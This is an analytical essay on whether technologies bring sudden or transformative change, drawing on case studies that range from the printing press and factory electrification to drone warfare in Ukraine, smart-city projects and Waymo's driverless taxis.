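AI Impacts had sought out likely jumps, so the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a list not compiled for that purpose, Wikipedia's history of technology. Mostly by reading their articles, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big one. He guessed that a third of these would still look large and robust after closer study, and so estimated a chance of about 10% that any given technology has such a discontinuity. Among technologies that do jump, the first big jump came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it began earlier, so he put the rate at about 1% a year.

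This sample has its own bias toward sudden change, because a Wikipedia list leaves out most forgotten technologies and a sudden change is one way to become famous. Sempere also conceded that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. The group behind the 38 trends had already measured eight of his technologies and found jumps in three, though he had rated a big jump as plausible in seven. Three in eight is close to his guess of one in three, but eight cases are too few for a precise estimate.

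Multiplying Sempere's two figures gives 0.1% a year, the same as the rate in the AI Impacts data. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI Impacts rate comes from trends chosen for their jumps and Sempere's comes from his own reading. For AI, he raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump, at about 2% a year if it happens at all, and said he had no principled method for the adjustment.

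Neither count covers recent AI. DeepMind's cyclone model gained about a decade of progress, right at the ten-year threshold, and is notable because the gain was in accuracy, a performance measure. Epoch AI's index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, which suggests a change in the rate of progress. Grace found that such changes often accompany jumps.

### When the curve is smooth and the change is not

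Johannes Gutenberg's printing press of about 1439 combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. By one estimate it cut the cost of a book about 340-fold. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* found no clear jump in either output or price. Its usual method gives jumps in output of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550, but the group gave these little weight because each output figure is a total for the previous hundred years. Historians estimated the totals before 1500 from surviving manuscripts. The price data for England include only 32 quotations from before 1450, and prices may already have fallen steeply when paper replaced parchment. Such coarse records provide little evidence of how abrupt the change was for people at the time.

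Printing did change the growth rate of Western Europe's book output, which had doubled about every 104 years and began to double every 43. Over three centuries, the old rate multiplies output about sevenfold and the new one about 126-fold. Before printing, the numbers of universities and monasteries and the growth of towns accounted for about 60% of the variation in output per person. After it, as the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden describe, falling prices drew in more readers, and bigger print runs lowered prices again. Output now depended on this feedback rather than on the growth of institutions, so printing passes the dynamics test without any robust jump.

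According to American Heritage's *What Hath God Wrought?* (2025), the speed of messengers and the reach of human sight limited how fast people could communicate for thousands of years. In 1844, Samuel Morse's telegraph line removed that limit over the 40 miles between Washington and Baltimore. The smooth series for telecommunications starts in 1840, so it can't show whether the telegraph broke an earlier trend.

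The Atlantic cable shows the opposite mismatch, a huge jump with little immediate effect. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the 1858 cable represented 2,085 years of progress, but it failed after six weeks. The 1866 cable was a smaller jump by the same measure, but it lasted. The economist Claudia Steinwender later found that the gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool narrowed by about a third once merchants could get news from the other market within a day or so.

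### Electric motors in steam factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electric generators. Thomas Edison's companies had opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

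In a steam factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was working. Owners stacked workshops on several floors to keep the shafts short, and arranged machines by their need for power rather than by the order of the work. A broken belt or engine could stop a whole department.

The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Both changes saved fuel, but power made up only a few per cent of a typical factory's costs. If power was 2% of costs, saving a quarter of it cut total costs by 0.5%.

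The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings with cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Unit drive needed new buildings, cheap power from utilities, and architects and engineers who had learned to design for it. Owners seldom scrapped a usable factory to adopt it, so it spread first in fast-growing industries that were already building new plants. In David's account, the motor and the building were complements, because the larger gains required changing both.

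Total factor productivity measures output against labour and capital together. The table uses John Kendrick's standard estimates for American manufacturing, with approximate figures for power.

| Period | Electric share of factory power at the end | Productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | About 25% | 0.7% |
| 1909–1919 | About 55% | 0.3% |
| 1919–1929 | About 80% | 5.3% |

Productivity rose by about 10% in the first 20 years and by about two-thirds in the next ten. Most of the switch to electric power came before the surge. Under AI Impacts' method, the size of the jump depends on how often productivity is measured. With one measurement per decade, the 1920s delivered about 94 years of extra progress. With yearly measurements, the first year of the surge was only about nine years ahead of trend, which is too little to count as a jump. Electrification changed the rate of progress,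 but that change took about 40 years to arrive. The case for calling it a qualitative transition is weaker than for printing because the new factories mostly made the same kinds of goods at lower cost, even though owners could not have gone back to shafts and steam without rebuilding.

Economists still dispute how much of the surge electricity caused. David reported that growth in electric motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the five-point acceleration. The comparison can't fully separate motors from other changes that came with them, such as assembly lines. David and Gavin Wright later also gave weight to the labour market, because mass immigration had ended and higher wages gave owners a reason to reorganise. The starting year, 1919, also followed a war that had disrupted production.

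Alexander Field argues that productivity in the wider economy grew faster between 1929 and 1941 than in the 1920s, when most of the gain was in manufacturing. Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer (2019) produced new estimates that cover more industries and adjust for the quality of labour. They found that growth was slower than earlier studies had estimated and was spread over many industries. They rejected both Field's claim that the 1930s were the century's best decade for productivity growth and the idea that one dominant technology, such as electricity, drove growth everywhere. There is therefore better evidence for the long delay between the first motors and the surge than for how much electricity contributed to it. A disappointing first decade for sensors and AI in existing buildings would be poor evidence that redesigned buildings will disappoint too, but one disputed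 episode can't establish that a surge will follow.

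## Sensors, networks and drones in war

Military theorists have long argued that sensors, networks and precise weapons matter only when an army joins them and reorganises to use them, much as electric motors transformed factories only after owners had redesigned the buildings around them. This version of the convergence claim is unusually easy to check, because the theorists wrote down their predictions decades before the war in Ukraine.

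### The revolution in military affairs

In the 1970s the United States began to develop guided weapons that could hit targets far behind the front, and sensors to find those targets. Soviet officers described how the two could be combined in a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network that links sensors, command posts and long-range weapons so that an army can strike distant targets soon after finding them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* traces the popular name for the change, a "revolution in military affairs", to the Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov in 1982.

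Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition. His office noticed how much these weapons worried the Soviets and at first saw this as a reason to invest more in them. In 1991 Marshall asked his military assistant, Andrew Krepinevich, to judge whether the Soviet theorists were right. In *The Military-Technical Revolution*, written ten years before its publication, Krepinevich (2002) concluded that they probably were.

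Krepinevich's definition of a military revolution has four parts: new technology, new military systems that use it, new ways of fighting and new forms of organisation. Combined, they fundamentally change the character of military operations. He thought capabilities might rise tenfold or more, possibly over several decades, and held that the size of the change, not its speed, made it revolutionary. He also expected the old concepts and measures of effectiveness to stop applying, which comes close to the dynamics test.

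He saw the 1991 Gulf War as a first glimpse of the new system. American forces linked satellites, aircraft and guided weapons, but this took nearly six months and realised only a fraction of the potential. He expected future opponents to respond with concealment, tunnels, movement and jamming.

People who accept the idea of a revolution in military affairs disagree about which past changes qualify. Krepinevich counts the railways, telegraphs and rifled guns of the mid-nineteenth century. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–20, applies a stricter standard in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026). He argues that railways and the telegraph transformed logistics and command but left the basic logic of battlefield doctrine largely intact. For him, a revolution makes established doctrines unreliable, so that forces which keep following them can no longer compete.

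### France in 1940

The standard example is Germany's defeat of France in about six weeks in 1940. All the major armies had access to engines, better aircraft and radio between the wars. By Krepinevich's account, Germany did far better than France, Britain or the Soviet Union at working out how to fight and organise with them on land. At sea, both the United States and Japan saw the potential of aircraft carriers and reorganised around them, and neither gained the kind of dominance that Germany had on land until 1942.

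Historians now dispute how much technology mattered to Germany's defeat of France. In WW2History's *Germany's new form of war*, Adam Tooze calls the technological explanation a complete myth and attributes the victory mainly to classical principles of war. The Germans had fewer and worse tanks than their opponents. They had a slight advantage in the air, largely because they took the great risk of committing their whole air force to the first assault. Frieser (1995), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the official German history of the campaign, found that the German victory was not inevitable. According to Weapons and Warfare, the German armed forces hardly ever used "blitzkrieg" as an official term, and journalists spread it after France fell.

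Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* points out that German tanks carried radios on General Heinz Guderian's orders, and that this gave them a decisive advantage over French tanks, many of which lacked proper radio equipment. Of the elements the Germans combined, radio best fits the convergence claim, because it let separate tanks act together.

The newer history undermines Krepinevich less than it might seem to, because he never claimed that better machines won the campaign. But it does weaken 1940 as proof of a huge gain in effectiveness, because if luck, risk and French mistakes mattered a lot, we can't tell from one campaign how much the new organisation contributed. *May 1940* (Murray and Knox, 2015) keeps the term "revolution in military affairs" for the German case but stresses how contingent and fragile it was.

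### Biddle's alternative

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that since about 1917 the results of land battles have depended mostly on force employment, meaning how armies use what they have. He thinks theorists of revolution look for the cause in the wrong place. Good armies take cover, spread out, hide, and use infantry, tanks and artillery together. When defending, they also arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves behind them. These methods are hard to master, so armies with similar weapons get very different results.

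In *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (2022), Biddle argues that quick breakthroughs need a "permissive" defender, one with shallow positions, few reserves or little will to fight, such as France in 1940. When the Germans attacked deep Soviet defences at Kursk in 1943, they failed. In CFR's *Military Strategy in the Contemporary World* (2023), he adds that the German offensive of March 1918 broke through with a million soldiers and only nine tanks, while a British attack built around tanks in July 1944 lost a third of all the British armour on the continent in three days.

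Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine in 2023 using three comparisons, the first of which concerns tanks. Estimates of Russia's losses in the first year range from half to 96% of its pre-war tanks, and Ukraine lost more than half. But Germany lost 113% of the tanks it had at the start of the year in 1943 and 122% in 1944, and few people called the tank obsolete then.

A loss rate can exceed 100% only if factories keep supplying new tanks, so this comparison partly reflects production. An army that starts the year with 100 tanks, receives 100 more and loses 113 has lost 113% of its starting number but 57% of all the tanks it had that year. Loss rates also fall when commanders keep tanks out of danger, where the tanks can survive without doing their old job.

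Biddle's second comparison, in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), concerns artillery. He estimates that Ukrainian guns, with drones finding targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per 100 shells, compared with about two in the First World War and three in the Second. He reads this as a steady increase of about 0.05 casualties per 100 shells each year, and therefore as evolution.

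Three figures are too few to distinguish steady growth from a late jump. Between the world wars, the rate rose by about one casualty per 100 shells in roughly 27 years. At that pace it would have reached about six by 2022, so the Ukraine estimate of eight is more than 50 years ahead of trend by the method AI Impacts used for past technologies. Small changes to the rounded early figures shrink or remove that jump. The Ukraine estimate is also uncertain because it assumes that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties and takes the total from Ukraine's defence ministry.

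Biddle's best evidence is the amount of ground each side gained in Ukraine. Russia took more than 110,000 square kilometres in less than a month in 2022. Ukraine then retook over 50,000 around Kyiv, and in September it recaptured more than 6,000 near Kharkiv in under two weeks. Yet Russia needed ten months to take Bakhmut, and Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed. Biddle notes in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* that drones, satellite surveillance and precision weapons were present in both the successes and the failure. The difference was the depth of the defences, which were shallow where they broke and deep where they held.

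The argument is strong for 2022 and 2023, but it treats drones as either present or absent. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* reports that Ukraine could make about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and projects a capacity of 7 million in 2026, a 1,400-fold increase. The early figure leaves out imported drones, so growth in use was smaller, but still enormous. If the effect of drones depends on how densely they cover the front, evidence from 2022 is of little use for judging their effect in 2026.

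### What drones and networks have changed in Ukraine

Ukraine has come close to building the system the Soviet theorists described. Its central part is Delta, software that combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic intelligence and soldiers into one shared map. Delta is a platform in the digital sense, whereas military writers often use the word for a tank or an aircraft. According to Zagorodnyuk, Delta has cut the time between seeing a target and striking it to minutes and sometimes seconds. He thinks much of the precision people attribute to drones comes from the shared map, since a drone with a short flight time is of little use to a crew that doesn't know where to send it.

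The result is a wide strip where any movement is dangerous. Myre (2026), in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*, describes a band about 10 to 20 miles wide on both sides of a front more than 700 miles long. The vast majority of casualties occur there, and the front has barely moved in four years. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, report that Ukrainian drones now also strike 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front, and that some Russian roads that had been usable since 2022 no longer are. By November 2026, DonPress' *Военный аналитик назвал особенности украинской килл-зоны на фронте* (2026) described the zone as a system of several layers.

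Zagorodnyuk writes that Russian forces have largely given up large formations and advance in groups of a few soldiers, because troops who gather in numbers usually suffer losses before they reach the enemy. Armies still take ground, but slowly. Horowitz and colleagues cite Ukraine's recapture of 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days in February 2026 as a notable success. Ukraine's advance near Kharkiv in 2022 was at least ten times as fast.

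### How far to trust the casualty figures

Zagorodnyuk says drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's force and cause more than 80% of enemy casualties. Horowitz and colleagues put the drones' share of casualties in the frontline zone at 75–85%. Three years earlier, some analysts thought artillery caused 80–90% of casualties on the Ukrainian side. Even if each figure is wrong by 20 points, the main cause of casualties has changed from artillery to drones.

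*302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's count up to late October. The ministry says that every case is on video in Delta and that Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, has checked it, according to the Ukrainian news digest *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (h.ua, 2026). Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told reporters that the real toll is higher because his pilots count only losses verified in Delta (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*).

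Video makes Ukraine's count of Russian losses from drone strikes better than a guess, but Ukraine is a party to the war and no independent body has audited the count. A video may not show how badly someone is hurt, and two crews may film the same soldier. Reports differ on whether the count covers all the wounded or only those who will never return to fight. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the same total, but ArmyInform is the Ukrainian military's news agency, so the article is not independent confirmation.

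The drones' share of all casualties is less certain than the count, because it also depends on an estimate of total Russian losses. Drones film their own strikes, whereas a shell's victims appear on video only if a drone happens to be filming, so the method probably favours drones. Public footage is also biased because, as Biddle points out, people post successful attacks and not failed ones. A higher figure that is often quoted is the share of strikes, many of which may hurt nobody. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes it to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov.

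The ministry's count also allows a rough comparison with Biddle's figure for artillery. Horowitz and colleagues expect Ukraine to make 5 to 6 million drones and similar machines in 2026, or roughly 4 to 5 million by late October. That works out to six or seven Russian casualties per 100 machines, close to the eight per 100 shells that Biddle estimated for 2022 and 2023. The rate for armed drones must be higher, because many of the machines watch, carry supplies or attack vehicles, and some are still in storage. But the average does not suggest that a drone is vastly more deadly than a shell. The larger changes are in the number of precise weapons Ukraine can afford and their range.

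More drones have not brought proportionally more casualties either. The monthly count stayed between about 26,000 and 34,000 from January to September 2026, although Ukraine's procurement agency says it ordered 300% more drones than in the previous year. Orders take time to arrive, and the count also depends on how many soldiers Russia sends forward. Brovdi attributed a rise in October to hidden mobilisation in Russia. Still, Biddle's theory would lead us to expect a flat count as supply grows, since soldiers adapt to a new danger by hiding and spreading out.

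### Countermeasures and machine guidance

Both sides adapt quickly. When the United States supplied guided rockets in 2022, Russian forces learned to jam the satellite signals the rockets relied on, which sharply reduced their accuracy. Zagorodnyuk reports that new designs now appear within months, weeks or sometimes days, because drone crews modify their own equipment and talk directly to manufacturers. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried (2025) calls the change a tactical revolution, but because countermeasures develop so fast, he doubts that drones will stay dominant.

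When advantages in equipment are short-lived, the army that reorganises fastest benefits most. Ukraine has reorganised a great deal, creating a separate drone service and letting brigades run their own workshops. Organisational adaptation is the part of Krepinevich's definition that people most often forget. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's recent improvement partly to drones but much more to better coordination of drones, infantry, artillery and other tools. Biddle would call that combined arms, and Krepinevich would call it organisational adaptation. Both think equipment alone explains little, but they disagree about whether the new combination produces a new kind of result.

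Machine learning has contributed less than the other parts of the system. Horowitz and colleagues describe a Ukrainian system that can continue an attack without a communications link once a person has chosen the target. Zagorodnyuk calls fully autonomous weapons immature and says most of the intelligence behind drone warfare is still human. Mandle (2026), writing for the US Army War College, regards drones as an evolution within the larger information revolution but thinks full autonomy might change this. Ukraine is therefore good evidence about joining sensors, networks and shared software, but weak evidence about adding AI to them.

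Connectivity is essential. In February 2026 Ukraine managed to restrict Russia's use of Starlink on long-range drones. The satellite network had let Russian crews steer the drones by live video over great distances. Ukraine made a five-day advance the same month, and Russia's loss of the connection and the growing number of Ukrainian drones may both have contributed.

### Has war changed in kind?

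The combination has a fairly good case for passing the function test. Even a perfect drone would need the map to know where to look, and the map cannot strike anything, so only the joined system can both find and hit targets. American forces could do this at long range in 1991, but only with control of the air and a limited stock of expensive weapons. Ukraine does it every day without controlling the air. Operators can also watch the ground from a long-range drone and choose a new target during the flight, which Zagorodnyuk says cruise missiles do not allow. A sceptic can reply that armies have always tried to see and strike further, and that Ukraine has done more of the same.

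The Soviet theorists foresaw this ability about 40 years early, which counts against the premise that nobody can predict a joined system in advance. They were much less accurate about its effects, including which side it would help. They expected quality to matter far more than quantity, and they expected defenders who waited to be attacked to find it increasingly hard to win. In Ukraine, cheap weapons in huge numbers matter a great deal, and the country has held most of its territory since Russia's 2022 invasion.

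The war passes the dynamics test only if attackers can no longer break through by concentrating their forces, as commanders have traditionally done. If concentrating troops now mostly attracts strikes, adding soldiers to an attack can lower its chances of success, much as extra cars reduce the flow on a congested road. Biddle argues that this pattern is not new, because massed attacks on deep, well-prepared defences have failed since 1917.

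A better test would use his own rule, which implies that thinly held positions should break. Zagorodnyuk says that Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of infantry. If thinly manned lines now hold because drones cover the ground behind them, the rule works only if drones count as depth and reserves. Extending the rule this way is reasonable, but it means accepting that machines now do a job that previously took large numbers of soldiers. The evidence since 2023 leans towards a real change in dynamics on this front.

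The current dominance of drones may not extend to other wars. Salinas and LeVay argued in 2025 that drones were leading a revolution, but their *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026) argues that drones mainly expose armies that cannot manoeuvre. They compare drones with medieval cavalry, which dominated because Rome's disciplined infantry had disappeared. In their view, an army that moved fast and controlled the air would drive drone crews from their positions. They admit that high casualties and slow attrition may come to define modern war. Their prediction is untested, because two large armies with many drones have not yet met before either had dug in. Zagorodnyuk replies that Iranian drones have strained even American and Gulf defences. That affects the cost of defending bases and cities, but it doesn't establish what would happen to an armoured advance.

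The reversal test is hardest to apply here, because an army that gave up its drones would still face the enemy's. The change could also end if one side found a lasting way to counter drones. *Ukraine and the Problem of Restoring Maneuver in Contemporary War* (Kagan, Kagan and colleagues, 2024) says the war is transforming warfare in ways that will affect all future conflicts, yet its main aim is to help Ukraine restore movement to the battlefield. If this is possible, the deadlock could end while the drone service, the factories and the shared map all remained.

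## Connected devices, smart cities and driverless cars

Civilian sensors, networks and machines usually belong to different owners, who connect them only if they expect to gain, whereas an army can order its units to put what they see on one shared map. Civilian projects of the past 15 years have mostly produced modest improvements, and driverless taxis are the clearest exception.

### Fifty billion devices

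The internet of things was the largest of these attempts. In 2010 Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of Ericsson, predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020, and the network-equipment maker Cisco made the same forecast in 2011. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that there were 21.7 billion at the end of 2020, of which only 11.7 billion were things such as meters, cars and machines. The rest were mostly phones and computers. In 2015 the consultancy McKinsey forecast that connected things would be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. In 2021 it estimated that they had produced $1.6 trillion in 2020, and cut its forecast for 2025 to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion.

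These are large numbers for a disappointment. They describe steady growth, though, and the forecasters had promised factories and cities that would run themselves.

Morabito and Tatipamula, who argue for physical AI agents, blame the shortcomings of connected devices on four faults: devices reported but did not act, makers' systems were incompatible, security was an afterthought, and nobody planned for the devices to last. Independent evidence supports most of this. In 2015, McKinsey found that staff on one oil rig with 30,000 sensors examined about 1% of the data. It also estimated that 40% of the potential value of connected devices required different systems to work together.

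Britain's smart meters had two of these faults. Many early ones stopped sending readings when a household changed supplier. In 2023 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that about 3 million meters were not working properly, and that about 7 million would need new communications equipment when phone companies closed their 2G and 3G networks.

Morabito and Tatipamula are right that connected devices have a security problem, but they overstate its scale. The study they cite on the Mirai software, by Antonakakis and colleagues, found a peak of about 600,000 infected devices, not the millions of cameras and video recorders they say it took over in 2016. Mirai got in by trying a short list of factory passwords, and it still made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many Americans for part of a day.

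The claim that devices only reported data is the weakest of the four. British engineers were already using detectors in the road to adjust traffic lights in the 1970s, although Morabito and Tatipamula write that smart cities could detect congestion but not react to it in real time. In Pittsburgh in 2012, Carnegie Mellon University researchers tested lights that continuously recalculated their timing at nine junctions, and journey times fell by about a quarter.

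Devices that can act don't guarantee a gain either. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon and colleagues (2022) gave smart thermostats to a random selection of households and followed their energy use for 18 months. Smart thermostats sense, decide and act, so they have everything Morabito and Tatipamula say the internet of things lacked. Brandon and colleagues found little evidence of energy savings, because residents kept overriding the efficient settings.

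People were also a large part of the problem in companies. Cisco surveyed 1,845 managers in 2017 and found that 60% of their connected-device projects had stalled at the trial stage. Only 26% of companies had completed a project they considered a full success. Cisco sold equipment for such projects, so it had little reason to exaggerate the failures. Managers most often named cooperation between computing staff and the rest of the business as what made projects succeed.

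### Quayside

In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, an agency of the Canadian, Ontario and Toronto governments, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan a neighbourhood on 12 acres of old industrial lakefront called Quayside. Sidewalk Labs belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and committed US$50 million to the planning.

Its master plan, published in June 2019, ran to more than 1,500 pages. Sensors would count pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and traffic lights would use the counts to give slow walkers more time. Stretches of kerb would switch between loading bays and walking space during the day. Robots would carry parcels through tunnels from a shared depot, and software would manage heating and electricity. A standard mount on street poles would let other companies attach their own devices. An independent "urban data trust" would decide who could collect data in public places and what they could do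 with it.

Opposition began well before the plan appeared. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising Sidewalk Labs, wanted every sensor to remove personal details as it recorded. She resigned in October 2018 after the company said it could not force other firms to do this. In December Ontario's auditor general criticised the selection process. Bidders had only six weeks to respond, and Sidewalk Labs had received more information beforehand than its rivals. In early 2019 the *Toronto Star* reported that the company wanted a share of the property taxes and rising land values of a much larger area. The published plan did extend to about 190 acres.

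By October 2019 Waterfront Toronto had made Sidewalk Labs give up the data trust and return to the original 12 acres. In May 2020, weeks before the agency's final vote, the company withdrew. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, wrote that the pandemic had made it "too difficult to make the 12-acre project financially viable" without sacrificing core parts of the plan.

Technical obstacles seem to have mattered little, since Waterfront Toronto's staff had reviewed 160 of the company's proposals and supported 144, some with conditions. The smaller site probably did more damage, because tunnels and data networks cost much the same however many buildings use them. A system costing C$95 million would come to C$0.5 million an acre over 190 acres and almost C$8 million an acre over 12. On this reading, Doctoroff and the critics were both partly right, because the dispute over data and land kept the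 project small, and a small project could not survive a weak property market.

Nobody ever ran the combined system, however, so Quayside provides no evidence about whether the lights, kerbs, robots and heating would have worked together. In 2022 Waterfront Toronto chose new developers, who proposed housing and a park.

### A taxi with nobody at the wheel

Alphabet did better with Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. The sensors in a Waymo taxi compensate for each other's weaknesses. Cameras can detect the colour of a traffic light but measure distance poorly. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures distance to within centimetres but can't detect the light's colour. Radar gives a coarse picture but works in fog and measures speed directly.

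The car compares these readings with a detailed map made beforehand to work out exactly where it is and where to expect lanes and signals. The map goes out of date whenever roadworks start, so live readings have to correct it. Learned models then forecast what each nearby driver, cyclist and pedestrian will do over the next few seconds, and choose a path. The ride-hailing platform matters because it lets Waymo accept only trips that its cars can handle, whereas someone who owned a driverless car would expect it to go anywhere.

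When a driverless car cannot determine what to do, it stops and sends a request to a remote worker. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 such stops in California from July to September 2026, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. If every stop had left a car stranded, the state would have had about 1,760 stranded taxis a day.

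Most of these parts are old. A research car at Carnegie Mellon used a neural network to steer in 1989, and in 1995 a German team's Mercedes drove itself for most of a trip from Munich to Denmark. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless desert race of about 140 miles, and the best entrant covered just over seven. Five vehicles finished the 2005 race. Ride-hailing apps existed by 2010. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be using driverless cars within five years, but Waymo did not open its driverless service to the public in Phoenix until 2020.

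Driverless cars were delayed because automating most of the driving does not remove the need for a driver. A taxi that drives itself 99% of the way still needs one, so the company still pays a full wage. Cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision have been on sale for years and remain an incremental advance. Removing the driver required the car to handle rare cases as well, or at least to stop safely and ask for help.

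Growth was quick after that. In February 2023, Waymo announced that it had driven its first million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2023). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and was giving over 400,000 a week by February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts 15 US cities in October.

Growth in rides has since slowed. Waymo (2025) expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Waymo reported 500,000 rides a week in March and still reported "over half a million" in mid-November, although its weekly mileage rose by about half between the spring and late November. Some of the extra mileage is empty driving. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California from July to September were driven without a rider. The state's air regulator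 estimated that human-driven ride-hailing cars ran empty for about 39% of their miles in 2018.

### Are they safer than people?

The best independent answer comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then kept only the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. This left about 22% of 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them, over about 50 million miles.

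That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places, or 64 crashes where people would have had about 200. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's. Crashes that caused injuries were 81% less frequent overall.

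Waymo reports almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82%, over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. Its figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,030 for human drivers over the same distance. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less frequent. Waymo's data are far more recent than those of IIHS. Waymo's published city totals show that its cars had driven about 221 million miles by March, so they drove as far in the next three months as in the whole period that IIHS studied.

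The agreement between the two is reassuring, but both depend on mileage that Waymo chooses to disclose. Other operators don't disclose theirs, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a passenger who would otherwise ride with an alert professional probably gains less than 68%. Deaths are too rare to compare, because the American average of about 1.2 per 100 million miles implies only about three in 270 million.

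Raw crash counts are a poor measure of safety while the fleet is growing. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its rate per mile fell. Single cases are also hard to interpret. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), the company said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to about 6 before the collision. Federal regulators opened investigations.

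Freeways are the largest gap in the evidence. The human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison come from ordinary streets, which have more junctions and lower speeds. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reported in November 2026 that California's motor-vehicle department had barred the taxis from freeways because of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, having already stopped them for more than two months earlier in the year. Waymo's cars all run closely related software, so a fault in one is probably present in thousands, whereas a human driver who misreads a work zone endangers only one stretch of road.

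Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, failed even though it also had cameras, radar, lidar, maps, remote workers and an app. In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

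Waymo passes the function test if the function is driving, since no earlier car could carry passengers across a city without a driver. The change is smaller for passengers, because a taxi ride is an old service. It is unclear whether Waymo passes the dynamics test. In principle the supply of drivers no longer limits the supply of rides, but Alphabet does not publish Waymo's own costs. Reversing the change would be easy for now, since human drivers still provide the same service in every city where Waymo operates.

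### Fast software in slow machines

Morabito and Tatipamula worry about putting fast-changing AI models into long-lived machines, partly because of the cost. Owners who keep upgrading pay for repeated safety certification and end up with machines running different versions. Buying new machines to keep pace costs even more, and owners who do neither have equipment that gradually stops working with everything else.

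Even before the current AI, connected devices could lose functions when an outside network closed. When AT&T shut down its 3G network in February 2022, some cars could no longer call for help automatically after a crash, though nothing in them had broken.

Waymo is partly a counterexample. It can send new software to all its cars, and in July it was testing its latest driving system in another vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Taxis also wear out quickly. At the spring's 3.9 million miles a week, a fleet of about 3,600 cars would average about 56,000 miles per car per year, more than four times what a typical American car covers. A taxi that lasts five or six years has less time to become too outdated for new software than a meter that is supposed to last fifteen. Sensors are harder to update than software. The previous generation of Waymo's system had 29 cameras and five lidars, and the current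 one has 13 and four, so engineers have to check a new model against each set.

The second half of the argument is about standards. Morabito and Tatipamula fear "agentic ossification", in which early choices about how machines identify themselves, communicate and stay within safety limits become too widespread to change. The internet has good precedents for this. Engineers published IPv6, a replacement for the internet's addressing system, in the 1990s, but about half of the traffic to Google still doesn't use it. Google got QUIC, a faster way of moving web data, into use early because it owned both the browser and the servers, but turning it into a common standard took years and a substantial redesign.

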